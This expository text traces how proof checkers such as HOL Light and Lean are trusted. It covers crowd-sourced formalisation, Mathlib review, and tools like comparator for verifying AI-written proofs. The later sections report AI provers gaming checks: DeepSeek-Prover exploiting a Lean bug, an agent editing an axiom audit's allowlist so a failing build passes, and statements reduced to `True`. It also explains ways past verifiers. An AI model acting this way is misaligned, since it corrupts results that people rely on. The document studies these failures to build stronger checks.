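The audit was partial. Adams left several supporting definitions unread, including those for distance and for counting the points in a set. The theorem he examined also assumes that the list of about 20,000 graphs used in the proof is complete and that many inequalities hold. He did not review these assumptions, since other parts of the project establish them. One of those parts ran in Isabelle, and another used about 600 separate HOL Light sessions and 5,000 hours of processing to prove 23,000 inequalities. Adams estimated that combining those sessions into one could take a month of computing. The list of graphs would need considerable rework first. He had also been involved in Flyspeck, so by his own standard the audit was not independent. He did establish that an outsider could check the largest part of the proof in a few days without reading any of its scripts.

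### Theorems that read as something else

The last stage of an audit depends on how the system displays formulas. Pollack had worried that a person might approve the formula shown on screen while the checker worked on a different one. *Pollack-inconsistency* (Wiedijk, 2012) turned this worry into a testable property. A system passes if it can read back any formula it has printed and get the same formula. Adams reports that the main proof assistants of the time failed this test, and refers to Wiedijk for examples from HOL Light, Isabelle, Rocq (then Coq) and Mizar.

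A harmless example arises because HOL Light did not display the types of variables. If a type has only one element, "for all x and y, x = y" is a correct theorem about that type. Printed without the type, it reads as a claim that any two things are equal. The inference is correct, and a user who knows which type is meant will not be misled. But if the user types the same characters back in, HOL Light interprets them as the general claim, which is false.

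A dishonest author can deliberately make a proof checker display a different theorem from the one proved. HOL Light allowed odd names for variables, and Adams named one `!y. y`, which in HOL Light's notation begins the statement "for every y, y …". He then proved the trivial theorem that some number x equals this variable. HOL Light displayed it as the false theorem that there is a number x equal to every number y.

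The proposed remedy is an unambiguous display, which would show the types of x and y in the first example and mark where the strange name begins and ends in the second. *HOL Zero's Solutions for Pollack-Inconsistency* (Adams, 2016) describes how Adams's own system, HOL Zero, does this. He offered $100 for any flaw in its logic or display, and the most recent flaw on his list dated from 2011. Reading formulas back correctly is not quite enough, because a system that swapped "true" and "false" both when printing and when reading would pass Wiedijk's test and still mislead its users. Adams therefore wanted, ideally, a formal proof that the display is faithful as well as unambiguous.

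Some checkers, such as Rocq's separate checker coqchk, printed the names of the theorems they had checked but not their statements, so a user could learn that a theorem with a promising name had a valid proof without learning what the theorem was.

Proof checkers could still accept invalid steps. Researchers found several soundness bugs in Coq 8.4 and one in Isabelle's 2013 release, and Adams thought others probably remained. But a contributor who wanted to deceive Flyspeck in 2014 would have gained little by submitting an invalid argument, because HOL Light's rules would normally have rejected it. It would have been easier to forge a theorem using innocent-looking code, or to prove something trivial and use a misleading name, definitions or on-screen display to make it look like the lemma Hales had paid for.

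## Large collaborations that accept proofs from strangers, 2020 to 2026

Thomas Hales paid people to prove lemmas for the Kepler conjecture and ran their scripts himself. Since 2020, several projects in Lean have invited anyone on the internet to contribute proofs, which a server checks.

An early project of this kind began in 2020, when Fields medalist Peter Scholze asked people who work on formal proofs to check one of his proofs. According to Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, nobody else knew the area well enough to confirm the argument. The volunteers called their work the Liquid Tensor Experiment, and half a year later they found that the argument was correct.

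Such projects usually work from a blueprint, a document in ordinary mathematical language that breaks a proof into definitions and lemmas. Software by Patrick Massot and others links each entry to its formal statement in Lean and draws a graph showing how the entries depend on each other and which are finished. Lean accepts a statement with `sorry` in place of its proof, so the organisers can publish the statements first. Someone can then prove lemma 40 from lemmas 12 and 31 before anybody has proved those two, and without knowing what lemma 40 is for.

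Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, organised a project of this kind in November 2023. It formalised a proof of the Polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture that he had written with three colleagues. Tao posted lists of open tasks on Zulip, the chat site where Lean users meet. Volunteers claimed tasks first come, first served and could give them back, and Tao kept track of the claims by hand.

Checking was a worse bottleneck in earlier open collaborations. Timothy Gowers's Polymath Project let anyone contribute ideas on a research problem, but people had to moderate and check every contribution. According to Quanta Magazine, Tao regarded this as perhaps the model's biggest challenge. His next project involved more than twenty million statements, far too many for moderators to check.

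### Twenty-two million questions

Tao launched the Equational Theories Project in September 2024, and *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) describes how it went. The project is about magmas, which are sets with one operation, ⋄, that combines any two elements into an element of the set. A law is an equation that must hold for all elements, such as x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x. One law implies another if every magma that satisfies the first also satisfies the second.

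Some of these questions are easy. The commutative law x ⋄ y = y ⋄ x does not imply the associative law x ⋄ (y ⋄ z) = (x ⋄ y) ⋄ z, and a table with two elements shows why:

```
 ⋄ | 0  1
---+------
 0 | 1  1        1 ⋄ (1 ⋄ 0)  =  1 ⋄ 1  =  0
 1 | 1  0        (1 ⋄ 1) ⋄ 0  =  0 ⋄ 0  =  1
```

The table is symmetric, so the operation is commutative, but the two calculations on the right give different results. By contrast, x ⋄ x = y ⋄ z does imply x ⋄ y = z ⋄ w, because if every product equals x ⋄ x, then all products equal one another.

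There are 4,694 different laws that use the operation at most four times. The project asked, for every ordered pair of different laws, whether the first implies the second, a total of 4,694 × 4,693 = 22,028,942 questions. No general method can answer all questions of this kind, but the project had answered all of its own by 14 April 2025. If the 4,694 trivial cases of a law implying itself are included, 8,178,279 implications (37 percent) are true and 13,855,357 are false.

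More than fifty people contributed, many of whom had never met. Each contribution followed the same path:

1. An organiser posts a task on GitHub, the site that hosts the project's files.
2. A contributor claims the task in a comment. A script makes sure that nobody else can claim it.
3. The contributor writes a Lean proof and submits a pull request, which is a proposal to change the project's files.
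4. A server compiles the project with the change, replays the proofs through the kernel, and runs lean4lean, a separately written checker. Reviewers also read the request.
5. If all is well, the change becomes part of the project.

The project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted this method. The method suited the Equational Theories Project unusually well because that project's statements all have the same form. Once reviewers accept the definition of a magma and the numbered list of laws, they can tell what a theorem claims by looking at two law numbers.

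### How much the machines did

Automated search settled most of the questions. There are about 4.3 billion possible tables for magmas with two to four elements, and a brute-force search through them took 165 hours of processor time. Together, 524 of these magmas refute 13,632,566 implications, which is 61.9 percent of the total and more than 96 percent of the false ones. A single table that satisfies 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594 refutes 459,400 implications.

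To prove the true implications, the contributors used automated theorem provers such as Vampire and Prover9, which search for proofs without human guidance. Most true implications followed from others. If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C, and reversing the order of the operation in both laws of a true implication gives another true implication. Only 10,657 true implications (0.13 percent) needed a direct proof, and people wrote very few of these by hand.

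People were more important for the hard cases. Perhaps two dozen of the false implications each required its own delicate construction. The hardest took several months, and several contributors wrote its final Lean proof, which is just over 4,000 lines long.

The publicly available language models of the time helped mainly with code for web pages and with autocompletion, although some participants had hoped they would write many of the proofs. In one case ChatGPT guessed a system of rewriting rules that settled every implication from one law, and the contributors could verify the guess formally. They also trained a small neural network to predict which implications hold. It was right 99.7 percent of the time, but this left about 66,000 wrong predictions and no way to tell which they were.

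### Turning a prover's output into a Lean proof

Vampire and Prover9 are complex programs that may contain bugs, so the project did not rely on their answers. Many provers can also output a certificate, which is a record of the steps they took. Contributors wrote scripts that turned these certificates into Lean files. One such file, made from Vampire's output, proves that law 999 implies law 86:

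```
law 999     x = y ⋄ ((z ⋄ w) ⋄ (y ⋄ x))
law 86      x = y ⋄ (z ⋄ (y ⋄ x))
```

The proof goes by contradiction:

1. Assume law 999, and suppose that law 86 fails for some elements a, b and c. Then a ≠ b ⋄ (c ⋄ (b ⋄ a)).
2. By law 999, every element is a product of two elements. So the product z ⋄ w in that law can be any element u, and x = y ⋄ (u ⋄ (y ⋄ x)) holds for all x, y and u.
3. Put a for x, b for y and c for u. The right-hand side of the inequality in step 1 then equals a, so the inequality says a ≠ a, which is impossible.

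The Lean file contains the same steps. The contributors had proved a Lean lemma for each kind of step that Vampire uses, and the file applies these lemmas one after another, so a faulty step would not have compiled.

A prover can also correctly prove a statement other than the one the user intended. Prover9 treats a variable without an explicit "for all" as if the "for all" stood at the front of the whole formula, which changes the meaning of some conditions. Contributors overlooked this and obtained false proofs of an implication about finite magmas. That implication and its mirror image are the only ones still open in the finite version of the problem. Such a proof would fail in Lean, where the contributor would also have to prove the misstated condition.

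### What Lean could not guarantee

Bolan and colleagues report that reviewers still had to read the formal statements. The server replays every proof because Lean lets users add declarations that bypass the kernel. To guard further against proofs that exploit loopholes, which an AI tool might submit, the project allowed only a small set of axioms and banned tactics that rely on Lean's compiler.

The software around Lean had no such protection. An indexing error in a script could have produced many false conjectures and wasted contributors' time. Nobody had formally verified the scripts that ran the checks on the server, so the organisers depended on testing and on reports from users.

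Lean checked only some of the 22 million answers directly. Compiling that many theorems would have taken too long, so the contributors formalised 10,657 true implications and 586,925 false ones, and ordinary programs outside Lean derive the rest using the two shortcuts described above. These rules are simple, and Bolan and colleagues point out that a single Lean theorem could in principle cover the entire graph. But the full set of answers currently depends on programs that no kernel has checked.

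### The argument that credit can separate from trust

Mathematicians who write a paper together usually know one another. They check each other's work and all take responsibility for the result, which fifty strangers in different time zones can't do.

In ordinary mathematics, reputation helps readers decide which long proofs to believe, and authors gain reputation by being right. If a kernel checks the proofs, readers no longer need reputation for that purpose, and a project has no reason based on correctness to prefer a professor's lemma to one from a newcomer, an anonymous contributor or an AI system. It can recognize other contributions, such as having the key idea, writing the code or keeping the project running. The Equational Theories Project published a document listing what each author did, using a standard set of research roles.

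There is good evidence that large projects can accept proofs from strangers. The Equational Theories paper has 34 authors, seven of whom list themselves as unaffiliated. Another open project, the Busy Beaver Challenge, determined that the longest a five-state Turing machine (a very simple model of a computer) can run before it stops is 47,176,870 steps. The final proof is in Rocq. The project's paper lists some authors only as mxdys, savask and Iijil, but readers who know nothing about them can still check the proof.

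AI systems have begun to contribute on similar terms. *Vertex Operator Algebras in Lean* (2026) describes a library in which people chose the targets and definitions and AI agents wrote all the Lean code. According to the authorship statement in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026), AI systems are not authors, and the kernel checks every mathematical claim they made, so nobody has to accept one "on authority". The human author takes credit for directing the work and publishes records of what the agents did. Credit for the work is therefore separate from the reason to trust it, though people may reasonably disagree about who should get the credit.

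The organisers of the Equational Theories Project chose a problem that suited a crowd. It had a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, and hardly anyone needed to build on a proof once it was finished. In other projects, people also care about things the kernel doesn't check, such as whether a proof is easy to build on.

In a discussion of a project on the prime number theorem (Lean Zulip, 2026), participants favoured naming AI systems as co-authors in the record of changes. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich asked whether code still counted as his own if he had pasted in parts of Claude's answers. In such a case, the only evidence of the code's origin is what the contributor chooses to disclose.

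Lean does not check whether a theorem is new, so it will accept a known one again under a different name. The Equational Theories contributors developed a theory of free magmas before they noticed that Mathlib already had one, and by then they did not think switching was worth the effort.

A participant in a Lean Zulip (2025) discussion wrote that machine-generated proofs can pass every test and still lack the insight that people gain while working on a proof. The Equational Theories Project had the same problem. Its contributors worked out a detailed theory of one law, and later found finite counterexamples that made the theory unnecessary for their purpose. Bolan and colleagues write that they would not have found the theory if they had found the counterexamples first. They suspect that using automated provers early made them miss other interesting proofs.

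### Why Mathlib reviews proofs that already compile

Good definitions and upkeep matter most in a library, where later authors depend on earlier work. Mathlib has required human review of every change since it began. Reviewers look at whether new material fits the rest of the library, and they teach newcomers how to write it. Correctness is not the reason for the review, since automatic checks already look for added axioms and attempts to manipulate the system (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, *Growing Mathlib*, 2025).

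A mathematical idea can usually be formalised in several correct ways, but some are easier to use than others. The choice of design also affects how fast a library builds. Anne Baanen reorganised Mathlib's general treatment of structure-preserving maps, which cut the number of instructions needed to build the whole library by 19 percent.

A proof can also compile today and fail next month. Lean's tactic `simp` simplifies a goal using facts the library has marked for that purpose. If the next line of a proof depends on the exact form `simp` leaves behind, it can break when someone marks a new fact. Mathlib automatically warns about this pattern. Lean itself also changes, with a new version every month. Between 2021 and 2023, volunteers moved about a million lines of Mathlib from Lean 3 to Lean 4, which are in effect different languages. They left more than 5,000 notes in the code about workarounds,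 of which roughly 1,500 remained in 2025.

This work takes people's time. Rothgang (2025), in *Scaling mathlib*, counted 28 maintainers, who make the final decision on changes, and 49 reviewers, who can recommend that the maintainers accept a change. Reviewers had recommended 1,659 of 4,986 merged pull requests. Many of the maintainers are volunteers with teaching or administrative jobs. Baanen and colleagues reported about 1,500 open pull requests, and the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* gave just under 2,000 for September 2025.

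The same guide allows AI-written code in Mathlib, but contributors must explain which tools they used and how. They must be able to vouch for all the code they submit and understand everything an AI system wrote. Otherwise, the guide warns, the contribution may have negative value, because other people will have to do the real work. In March 2026 it described AI-written code as still far below the library's standards. It asks people not to submit code to Mathlib if they want to help without learning to write Lean by hand.

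Mathlib doesn't accept people and AI systems on equal terms, even though the kernel checks their proofs in the same way, because review takes up experts' time. A machine can check a proof easily, but an expert has to judge whether a definition will be useful to later authors, and AI systems have made it much easier to produce code that needs this judgement. *ProofJudge* (2026) describes the result as a heavy burden on skilled reviewers.

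In an exchange on the Lean Zulip, a contributor offered Mathlib a set of number theory files that were apparently the output of a language model. Most of the entries defined statements without proving them. One was labelled as an identity about the Fejér kernel, a function used in Fourier analysis, but it said only that `True` holds for every positive y and every x. Lean accepts such a definition, so someone had to read it to find that it was empty, though an experienced reader saw this at once.

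More careful AI-assisted work can get further. In May 2026 the Lean community's *Maintainers page* listed a newcomer's 151-line pull request labeled "LLM-generated". The contributor had refined the code with Claude Code, and a reviewer had recommended it to the maintainers. The pull request had been in review for 43 days and was waiting for changes from the contributor.

Research on AI-written proofs gives the maintainers some support. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (2026) had experts review a formalisation produced largely by AI. Duplicated definitions and lemmas too specific to reuse can remain after every `sorry` is gone, and fixing them can require judgement about what later authors will need. *Lean Census* (2026) compared whole libraries and found that the AI-generated ones had longer proofs and more of their text in declarations used only once. Proofs that Mathlib's own community wrote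 for a single purpose had a similar structure, so some of the difference may come from what the code was for. *Lean Census* does not settle whether its measurements match reviewers' judgements of quality.

### Libraries without human review

A participant on the Lean Zulip asked what would happen if someone copied Mathlib, let AI systems add poorly written proofs without review, and paid for them to maintain it. The participant wrote that many people thought this was a bad idea, but that it was hard to give a coherent argument against it. AI systems might be able to repair whatever broke as long as the money lasted.

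*Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, by thequantummilkman, quotes a proposal by Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin for a repository called "merely true". The repository would accept anything that compiles without `sorry` or new axioms, with no human review. Whenever Mathlib moved to a new version of Lean, the maintainers would delete every file that no longer compiled and hope that someone repaired it. thequantummilkman worries that large parts of the repository would regularly disappear.

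Even this library would turn away anonymous and pseudonymous accounts. Contributors could rewrite or delete one another's work, and according to the proposal, the only protection against bad behaviour is that every account has an identifiable, reputable owner. The kernel would reject a stranger's false theorem but couldn't stop them from deleting a true one. mxdys, who helped settle the fifth Busy Beaver number, would have to give up the pseudonym to get an account.

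Tau Ceti is a library that the Lean FRO, which develops Lean, is incubating with the Mathlib Initiative. People write the plans for what to formalise and the review criteria, and AI systems write and review all the code. Tau Ceti's founders want the library to be coherent and reusable, and they call it an experiment.

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics (2026)* points out that anyone who uses such a library must decide how far to trust the AI reviewers. It suggests checking definitions by using them as well as by reviewing them. AI systems are good at writing simple tests that would fail if a definition were wrong, and a definition that passes many of them deserves more confidence, whoever wrote it.

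## Checking proofs written by AI systems, 2024 to 2026

People who contribute lemmas to open projects usually intend to prove them, but an AI prover in training only learns to produce what its checker accepts. The developers of systems such as AlphaProof, DeepSeek-Prover and Kimina-Prover have a language model generate thousands of candidate proofs, run each one through Lean, and adjust the model to produce more of whatever passed. A file can compile even if it contains unfinished proofs, unsound axioms or altered theorems. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026) warn in *AXLE* that if the check accepts these, training teaches the model to produce them.

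In 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small model from the company DeepSeek, produced "proofs" that depended on a flaw in Lean 4.9.0, by the company's own account. A common tactic in that version sometimes failed to report that it had left a proof unfinished. Adams had imagined a Flyspeck contributor who had money at stake and knew of a back door, but a model trained with reinforcement learning can find a back door without any such person.

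According to Jason Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025), people believed before the DeepSeek proofs that only suspicious code placed in front of a theorem could make Lean skip the kernel. The DeepSeek proofs did this with everyday tactics inside the proof. Rute calls this reward hacking, but stresses that the term doesn't imply a devious plan. A model tries millions of things, one happens to trigger a bug, and training makes the model repeat it.

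In the same discussion Chris Bailey asked whether the flaw had only inflated DeepSeek's reported results or had made the model worse. A programmer who goes by GasStationManager replied that the model was worse. GasStationManager wrote that "the proof checker defines the reward function", and that the model had probably learned to use the trick where correct feedback could have taught it a real proof.

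People can't make up for a weak check by reading everything. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of AI agents a topic and told them to make progress. Within weeks the agents had written so many notes, paper drafts and formal proofs that the two researchers expected a full review to take months.

### No errors in the editor

Lean's guidance on validating proofs describes four checks, each stricter than the last. The first is the blue double check mark in the editor, or a build that finishes without errors or warnings. It shows that the kernel accepted a proof of the statement from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imports. It catches missing cases, a `sorry` in the theorem itself, and mistakes in tactics.

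The user still has to assume that whoever wrote each imported file was honest, checked what their theorems mean, and added no unsound axioms. That is a modest assumption for someone who imports only Mathlib. But in a large AI-written project, the system that wrote the final theorem probably wrote most of the imported files too.

A build also checks only the files that Lean compiles. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated the verified C compiler CompCert from Rocq to Lean in six weeks. The whole project appeared to build, but the first global audit found that Lean had compiled only the top-level file, which imported none of the translated files. The audit also found 1,091 statements that had been reduced to `True`, which can be proved in one step. The team fixed both problems before relying on later checks.

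### The list of axioms

The second check is to run `#print axioms` on the theorem. The output should contain at most the three standard axioms. The Lean Language Reference states them as follows, apart from some technical detail:

```
propext            (a ↔ b) → a = b
Classical.choice   Nonempty α → α
Quot.sound         r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
```

By `propext`, two statements are equal if each implies the other. For any n, "n is even" and "n + 2 is even" imply each other, so a proof may replace one with the other anywhere, including inside a larger formula.

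Lean's axiom `Classical.choice` takes a proof that a type has at least one element and returns an element, without giving a method for finding it. Mathematicians need it for the axiom of choice, and Lean's library uses it to derive the rule that every statement is either true or false. Lean can't run a program whose result depends on this axiom, because the axiom provides nothing to compute. Lean's textbook describes this as a drawback of adding axioms, even ones that everybody believes.

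The axiom `Quot.sound` is for treating different things as the same. For example, to define the hours on a clock, one can start from the natural numbers and let `r` relate any two that differ by a multiple of 12. `Quot.mk r` sends each number to its hour. By the axiom, related numbers have the same hour, so 3 and 15 do. Without it, Lean would still have the hours but couldn't prove that those two are equal.

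Carneiro's consistency result covers a logic that includes these three axioms, and Lean's developers call them benign.

For a `sorry`, the list shows `sorryAx`, an axiom that yields a proof of any statement at all. Lean also inserts it when a proof contains an error. The theorem with the gap gets a warning, but a theorem that relies on it does not:

```
theorem helper (n : Nat) : n ≤ n * n := sorry
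theorem seven : 7 ≤ 7 * 7 := helper 7
#print axioms seven    -- 'seven' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The editor shows blue check marks beside `seven` because its own proof is complete. Here `helper` is true and somebody could finish its proof, but the check marks would look the same if `helper` were false.

An author can also assume a lemma that is too hard to prove without adding an axiom, by making it a hypothesis of the theorem. The theorem then reads "if this lemma holds, then …". The kernel checks this weaker claim correctly, and the assumption doesn't appear in the axiom list. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), about an AI formalisation in quantum complexity theory, notes that its axiom audit can't detect such hypotheses, so the project relies on other checks and on mathematical review to find them. *KAPPA* (2026), a system in which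 AI agents check proofs from statistics papers, has a script that records which hypotheses each final proof uses. Hypotheses can remain in a statement after the author has rewritten the step that needed them, so KAPPA reports an outside assumption as a condition of the result only if it is mentioned in a hypothesis that the proof uses.

### Calculations that the kernel does not repeat

Some proofs reduce to a long calculation. With Lean's `decide` tactic, the kernel does the calculation by its own rules, which is slow. With `native_decide`, Lean compiles the calculation to machine code, runs it, and adds an axiom stating that the answer is right. The kernel checks the rest of the proof but accepts the answer without checking it.

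This adds the compiler, which is far more complicated than the kernel, to the trusted base, along with every library function for which developers have written fast code to run in place of the logical definition. In the discussion on Rute's proposal, Niels Voss estimated that there were hundreds of these replacements and thought it very unlikely that all of them were correct.

In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits reported that the compiled version of a string-slicing function in Lean disagreed with its logical definition on an extreme input. This mismatch was enough to produce a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem with blue check marks (Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*). The error was not in the kernel, and the proof's axiom list showed the extra axiom. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days.

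Up to Lean 4.28, every use of native evaluation appeared in the axiom list as the single entry `Lean.trustCompiler`. Since 4.29, each calculation has its own axiom, so a reader can see which results a proof takes on trust. Independent checkers cannot confirm these results because they don't include Lean's compiler. Lean's developers still consider native evaluation generally trustworthy inside an honest tactic such as `bv_decide`, which proves facts about fixed-width machine numbers, because the code it depends on is fixed and vetted. If any author can choose what code to run, however, a proof's reliability can depend on any library function whose compiled implementation has been replaced.

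### Replaying the proofs

During a build, Lean keeps its record of accepted theorems in the same running program that executes the author's tactics, so a tactic can add a theorem that the kernel never checked. Bugs in how Lean handles this record, for instance when it processes several proofs in parallel, can also cause errors.

The third check therefore reads the finished files back from disk and sends every declaration through the kernel again. The tool `lean4checker` did this, and Lean's developers built it into version 4.28 as `leanchecker`. With the option `--fresh`, it also rechecks the imports. It assumes that the files on disk have a valid format and that nothing malicious ran during the build, because no check can be trusted on a computer that a hostile project has taken over.

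Replay doesn't compare the result with anything. According to Rute, it would not have been enough in the DeepSeek case, because it doesn't check whether the expected theorem exists. It also accepts a file that changes the meaning of the symbols in its own theorem statement, so that the theorem reads as intended but claims something else.

### Comparison with a trusted statement

In May 2025 Rute proposed an official tool with two inputs, a reference statement from someone trusted and a candidate proof from anyone. He wanted its developers to treat any wrong acceptance as seriously as a kernel bug. By October, as he records in *FRO's new verifier* (Rute, 2025), the Lean FRO was developing a verifier. The result, comparator, grew out of a series of competitions for AI systems on mathematical problems. According to Reservoir's *Comparator* page in Lean's package index, it works like this:

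1. The user writes a challenge file that contains the theorem's statement with `sorry` for its proof, and lists the axioms that a proof may use.
2. Comparator builds the challenge and the author's solution inside a sandbox, which limits where the code can write, and exports both.
3. It confirms that every definition the challenge's statement depends on is the same in the solution.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the permitted axioms.
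5. It replays the solution through Lean's kernel and, if the user wishes, through nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust.

The third step covers definitions as well as the theorem, so a solution that changes what a symbol means fails even if its statement looks unchanged. Comparator also avoids loading Lean's compiled files, because a specially crafted one could exploit a flaw in the program that reads it. Kernels have had soundness bugs, and running nanoda means that an invalid proof has to get past two separately written programs.

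The user still relies on Lean's logic, the sandbox, comparator's own code, and the assumption that no single bug affects both kernels. The user must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since its code could have altered the challenge file. A person must also have stated the intended theorem correctly in that file. Lean's guidance advises anyone in doubt to examine every definition behind the statement, especially custom notation.

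Some challenges ask for an answer as well as a proof, such as "find x such that …". The solver fills in a blank definition, and comparator checks that it has the right type and uses only permitted axioms, so an answer that merely restates the question can pass. Comparator's documentation therefore says that an additional reviewer, possibly a person, must look at every such solution. Axiom Math's *verify_proof* documentation gives the same warning about its own tool, and adds that what counts as a proper closed-form answer may be a philosophical question that Lean can't settle.

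Lean's guidance on when to use comparator has become stricter. An earlier edition reserved it for proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions. The May 2026 edition added unaligned AI. By November 2026, Lean's developers recommended it for any proof that might be malicious, and they count all unreviewed AI work as potentially malicious.

### What the faster checkers give up

Comparator is slow, and training requires checking thousands of candidate proofs at a time. Bailey predicted in 2025 that AI developers would not accept one tool for every purpose, because rechecking everything suits a high-profile result but not a training loop. Two other tools also compare a proof with a trusted statement but recheck less.

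GasStationManager wrote SafeVerify before comparator existed. According to its Reservoir page, SafeVerify takes a compiled reference file and a compiled submission and runs the contents of both through the kernel again. It then compares the statements and inspects the axioms in the replayed versions, so tampering during the build doesn't affect the comparison. It does not replay the imports.

This became a practical problem in September 2025, when the AI system Gauss produced a Lean proof of a strong form of the prime number theorem that ran to many files. Rute (2025), in *Checking large AI generated projects*, asked how anyone should check it, since SafeVerify then handled only single files. Carneiro explained that the parts can be checked separately. If a checker confirms each file on the assumption that its imports are correct, and somebody has confirmed the imports in the same way, the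 whole project is correct. Rute then suggested a procedure:

1. Extract the main theorem and the definitions it needs into a template project, with `sorry` for the proofs.
2. Have a person read the template.
3. Run lean4checker on the full project.
4. Use SafeVerify or a similar tool to compare each template file with the finished one.

Axiom Math's `verify_proof` offers the least protection of these tools. It is available through AXLE, a free online service that had handled more than 500 million requests by June 2026. `verify_proof` rejects a candidate that contains `sorry`, uses an axiom outside the standard three, uses functions marked as unsafe, or has a statement that doesn't match the reference. It does not replay proofs, so it relies on every theorem in Lean's record having gone through the kernel. According to its documentation, a sufficiently creative adversary can exploit this,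 and people with untrusted code should use the slower tools.

Xin and colleagues ran all three on 1,000 requests drawn at random from the service's traffic, on the same computer and with a limit of ten minutes each.

| | `verify_proof` | SafeVerify | comparator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What goes through the kernel again | Nothing | The submitted file | The whole solution, with its imports |
| Second kernel available | No | No | Yes |
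| Median time per request | 0.97 s | 10.1 s | 95.7 s |
| Requests per second | 0.43 | 0.107 | 0.026 |
| Requests with a verdict in time | 100% | 99.9% | 93.8% |

At these rates, checking 10,000 candidates on the test machine would take about six and a half hours with `verify_proof` and about four and a half days with comparator.

`verify_proof` and comparator gave the same verdict on all 938 requests that comparator finished. SafeVerify disagreed with `verify_proof` on 7 of 999 requests. In all 7, SafeVerify rejected a valid proof because Lean gives private helper lemmas different internal names in different files.

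Comparator rejected 880 of the 938 proofs, and `verify_proof` rejected all 880 as well. Because the requests came from ordinary use of the service, this is good evidence that `verify_proof` works in ordinary use, but weak evidence that it would stop someone determined to get an invalid proof accepted. Xin and colleagues, most of whom work at Axiom Math, found no request that wrongly passed `verify_proof` and failed a slower tool, but they note that someone can deliberately craft one. They say they chose speed for cooperative users. They recommend the tool for training, but their test doesn't cover a model that trains against `verify_proof` for months and is under constant pressure to find a way past it. A developer could reduce the risk by running `verify_proof` on every candidate, and comparator on a random sample and on every proof the developer reports.

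### Keeping the check out of the author's reach

An AI agent that works on a whole project may be able to edit the files that define the check. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* reports a case from 20 May 2026. The project had an automatic audit that stopped the build if a main theorem depended on an unexpected axiom. The build failed because one theorem relied on a lemma that still contained `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. An agent assigned to repair the failure added the placeholder to the audit's list of expected axioms, which would have let the build pass. Another audit detected the change fourteen minutes later. The list was then restored and the lemma proved.

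The axiom list had worked as intended here, but the author could change what counted as a pass. Other projects have taken precautions. The audit script in *KAPPA* rebuilds the project privately and compares the output, checks that nobody has altered the audit tool, compares the theorem statements with fingerprints from an earlier snapshot, and records who last wrote the files under audit.

*LLM2Cert* (2026) gives the model less to edit. The model returns only a proof and helper lemmas for a theorem whose statement the pipeline has locked with a hash, a short code that changes if the text changes. The pipeline rejects any response that contains `sorry`, a new axiom or an import, then compiles the proof and checks which axioms it uses. If the model returns a claim that the theorem is false, it must include an exact counterexample. Otherwise, the pipeline prompts it to keep trying to prove the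 theorem.

### Solve counts after an audit

Developers usually report a prover's skill as the number of benchmark problems it solves, and for some years a problem counted as solved if its proof compiled and didn't contain the word `sorry`. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, tested whether these checks are enough. They ran DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on PutnamBench, a set of problems from a difficult undergraduate competition, and inspected the axioms of every proof that compiled.

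The study used the model in two ways. In plain sampling, the model writes complete proofs independently. In tree search, it also proposes intermediate steps, and the search returns more often to steps that led to compiled proofs. With 32 attempts per problem, the audit removed 4 proofs from plain sampling and 11 from tree search. With 128 attempts, it removed 8 from plain sampling and 19 from tree search. All of these proofs had passed both usual tests but depended on `sorryAx`. The most successful prover in the study solved 36 of 659 problems with tree search and 128 attempts, so 19 invalid proofs would badly distort a comparison between models.

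Tree search lost more proofs than plain sampling at both budgets, as one would expect from a method that returns to whatever the compiler accepted. Vamshi and Yang decline to attribute the difference to this, and the counts come from a single model that was already known to use the Lean 4.9.0 flaw. The results do establish that searching the text for `sorry` isn't a substitute for inspecting the axioms.

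A text search for `sorry` can also suggest gaps that don't exist. In August 2026 OpenAI published ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) points out that challenge files for comparator contain `sorry` on purpose, so finding one in the repository doesn't mean a main proof has a gap. The project's own records listed no uses of `sorry` for any of the ten principal results. Mathematicians still had to ask whether the formal statements matched OpenAI's claims.

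Published proofs have done better than Vamshi and Yang's raw output. *ProofGate*, by Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu, checked 635 released proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover-72B on miniF2F, a benchmark of competition problems. None contained `sorry`. All 438 DeepSeek proofs and 186 of the 197 Kimina proofs used only the three standard axioms. The other 11 Kimina proofs relied on `native_decide`, so they would fail a standard that forbids trusting the compiler.

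Yang and colleagues could not check proofs from a third prover, Goedel-Prover-V2, because the files released as its miniF2F proofs were the benchmark's problem statements, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

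## False proofs accepted by kernels in 2026

Every check described so far depends on a kernel. Comparator can stop an author from swapping the statement or skipping the check, but it still reports success if the kernel accepts an invalid proof. In 2026 people used AI systems to attack the kernels, and by September they had several false proofs, without `sorry` or added axioms, that Lean's official kernel accepted.

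People who exploit kernel bugs usually try to prove `False`, because any other statement, such as the Riemann Hypothesis or its negation, then follows in one more line.

### Before the summer

Lean had a good record until then. *Lean4Lean* (2024) notes that news of a soundness bug in Rocq came up periodically, because its kernel has many features that interact. Lean's designers advertised simpler foundations and several external checkers as reasons to expect better. Nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history, but Lean 4 is an almost complete rewrite, so that record is little evidence of its soundness. Mario Carneiro is trying to prove the correctness of lean4lean, a version of the Lean 4 kernel written in Lean itself, and this work had already exposed one soundness bug.

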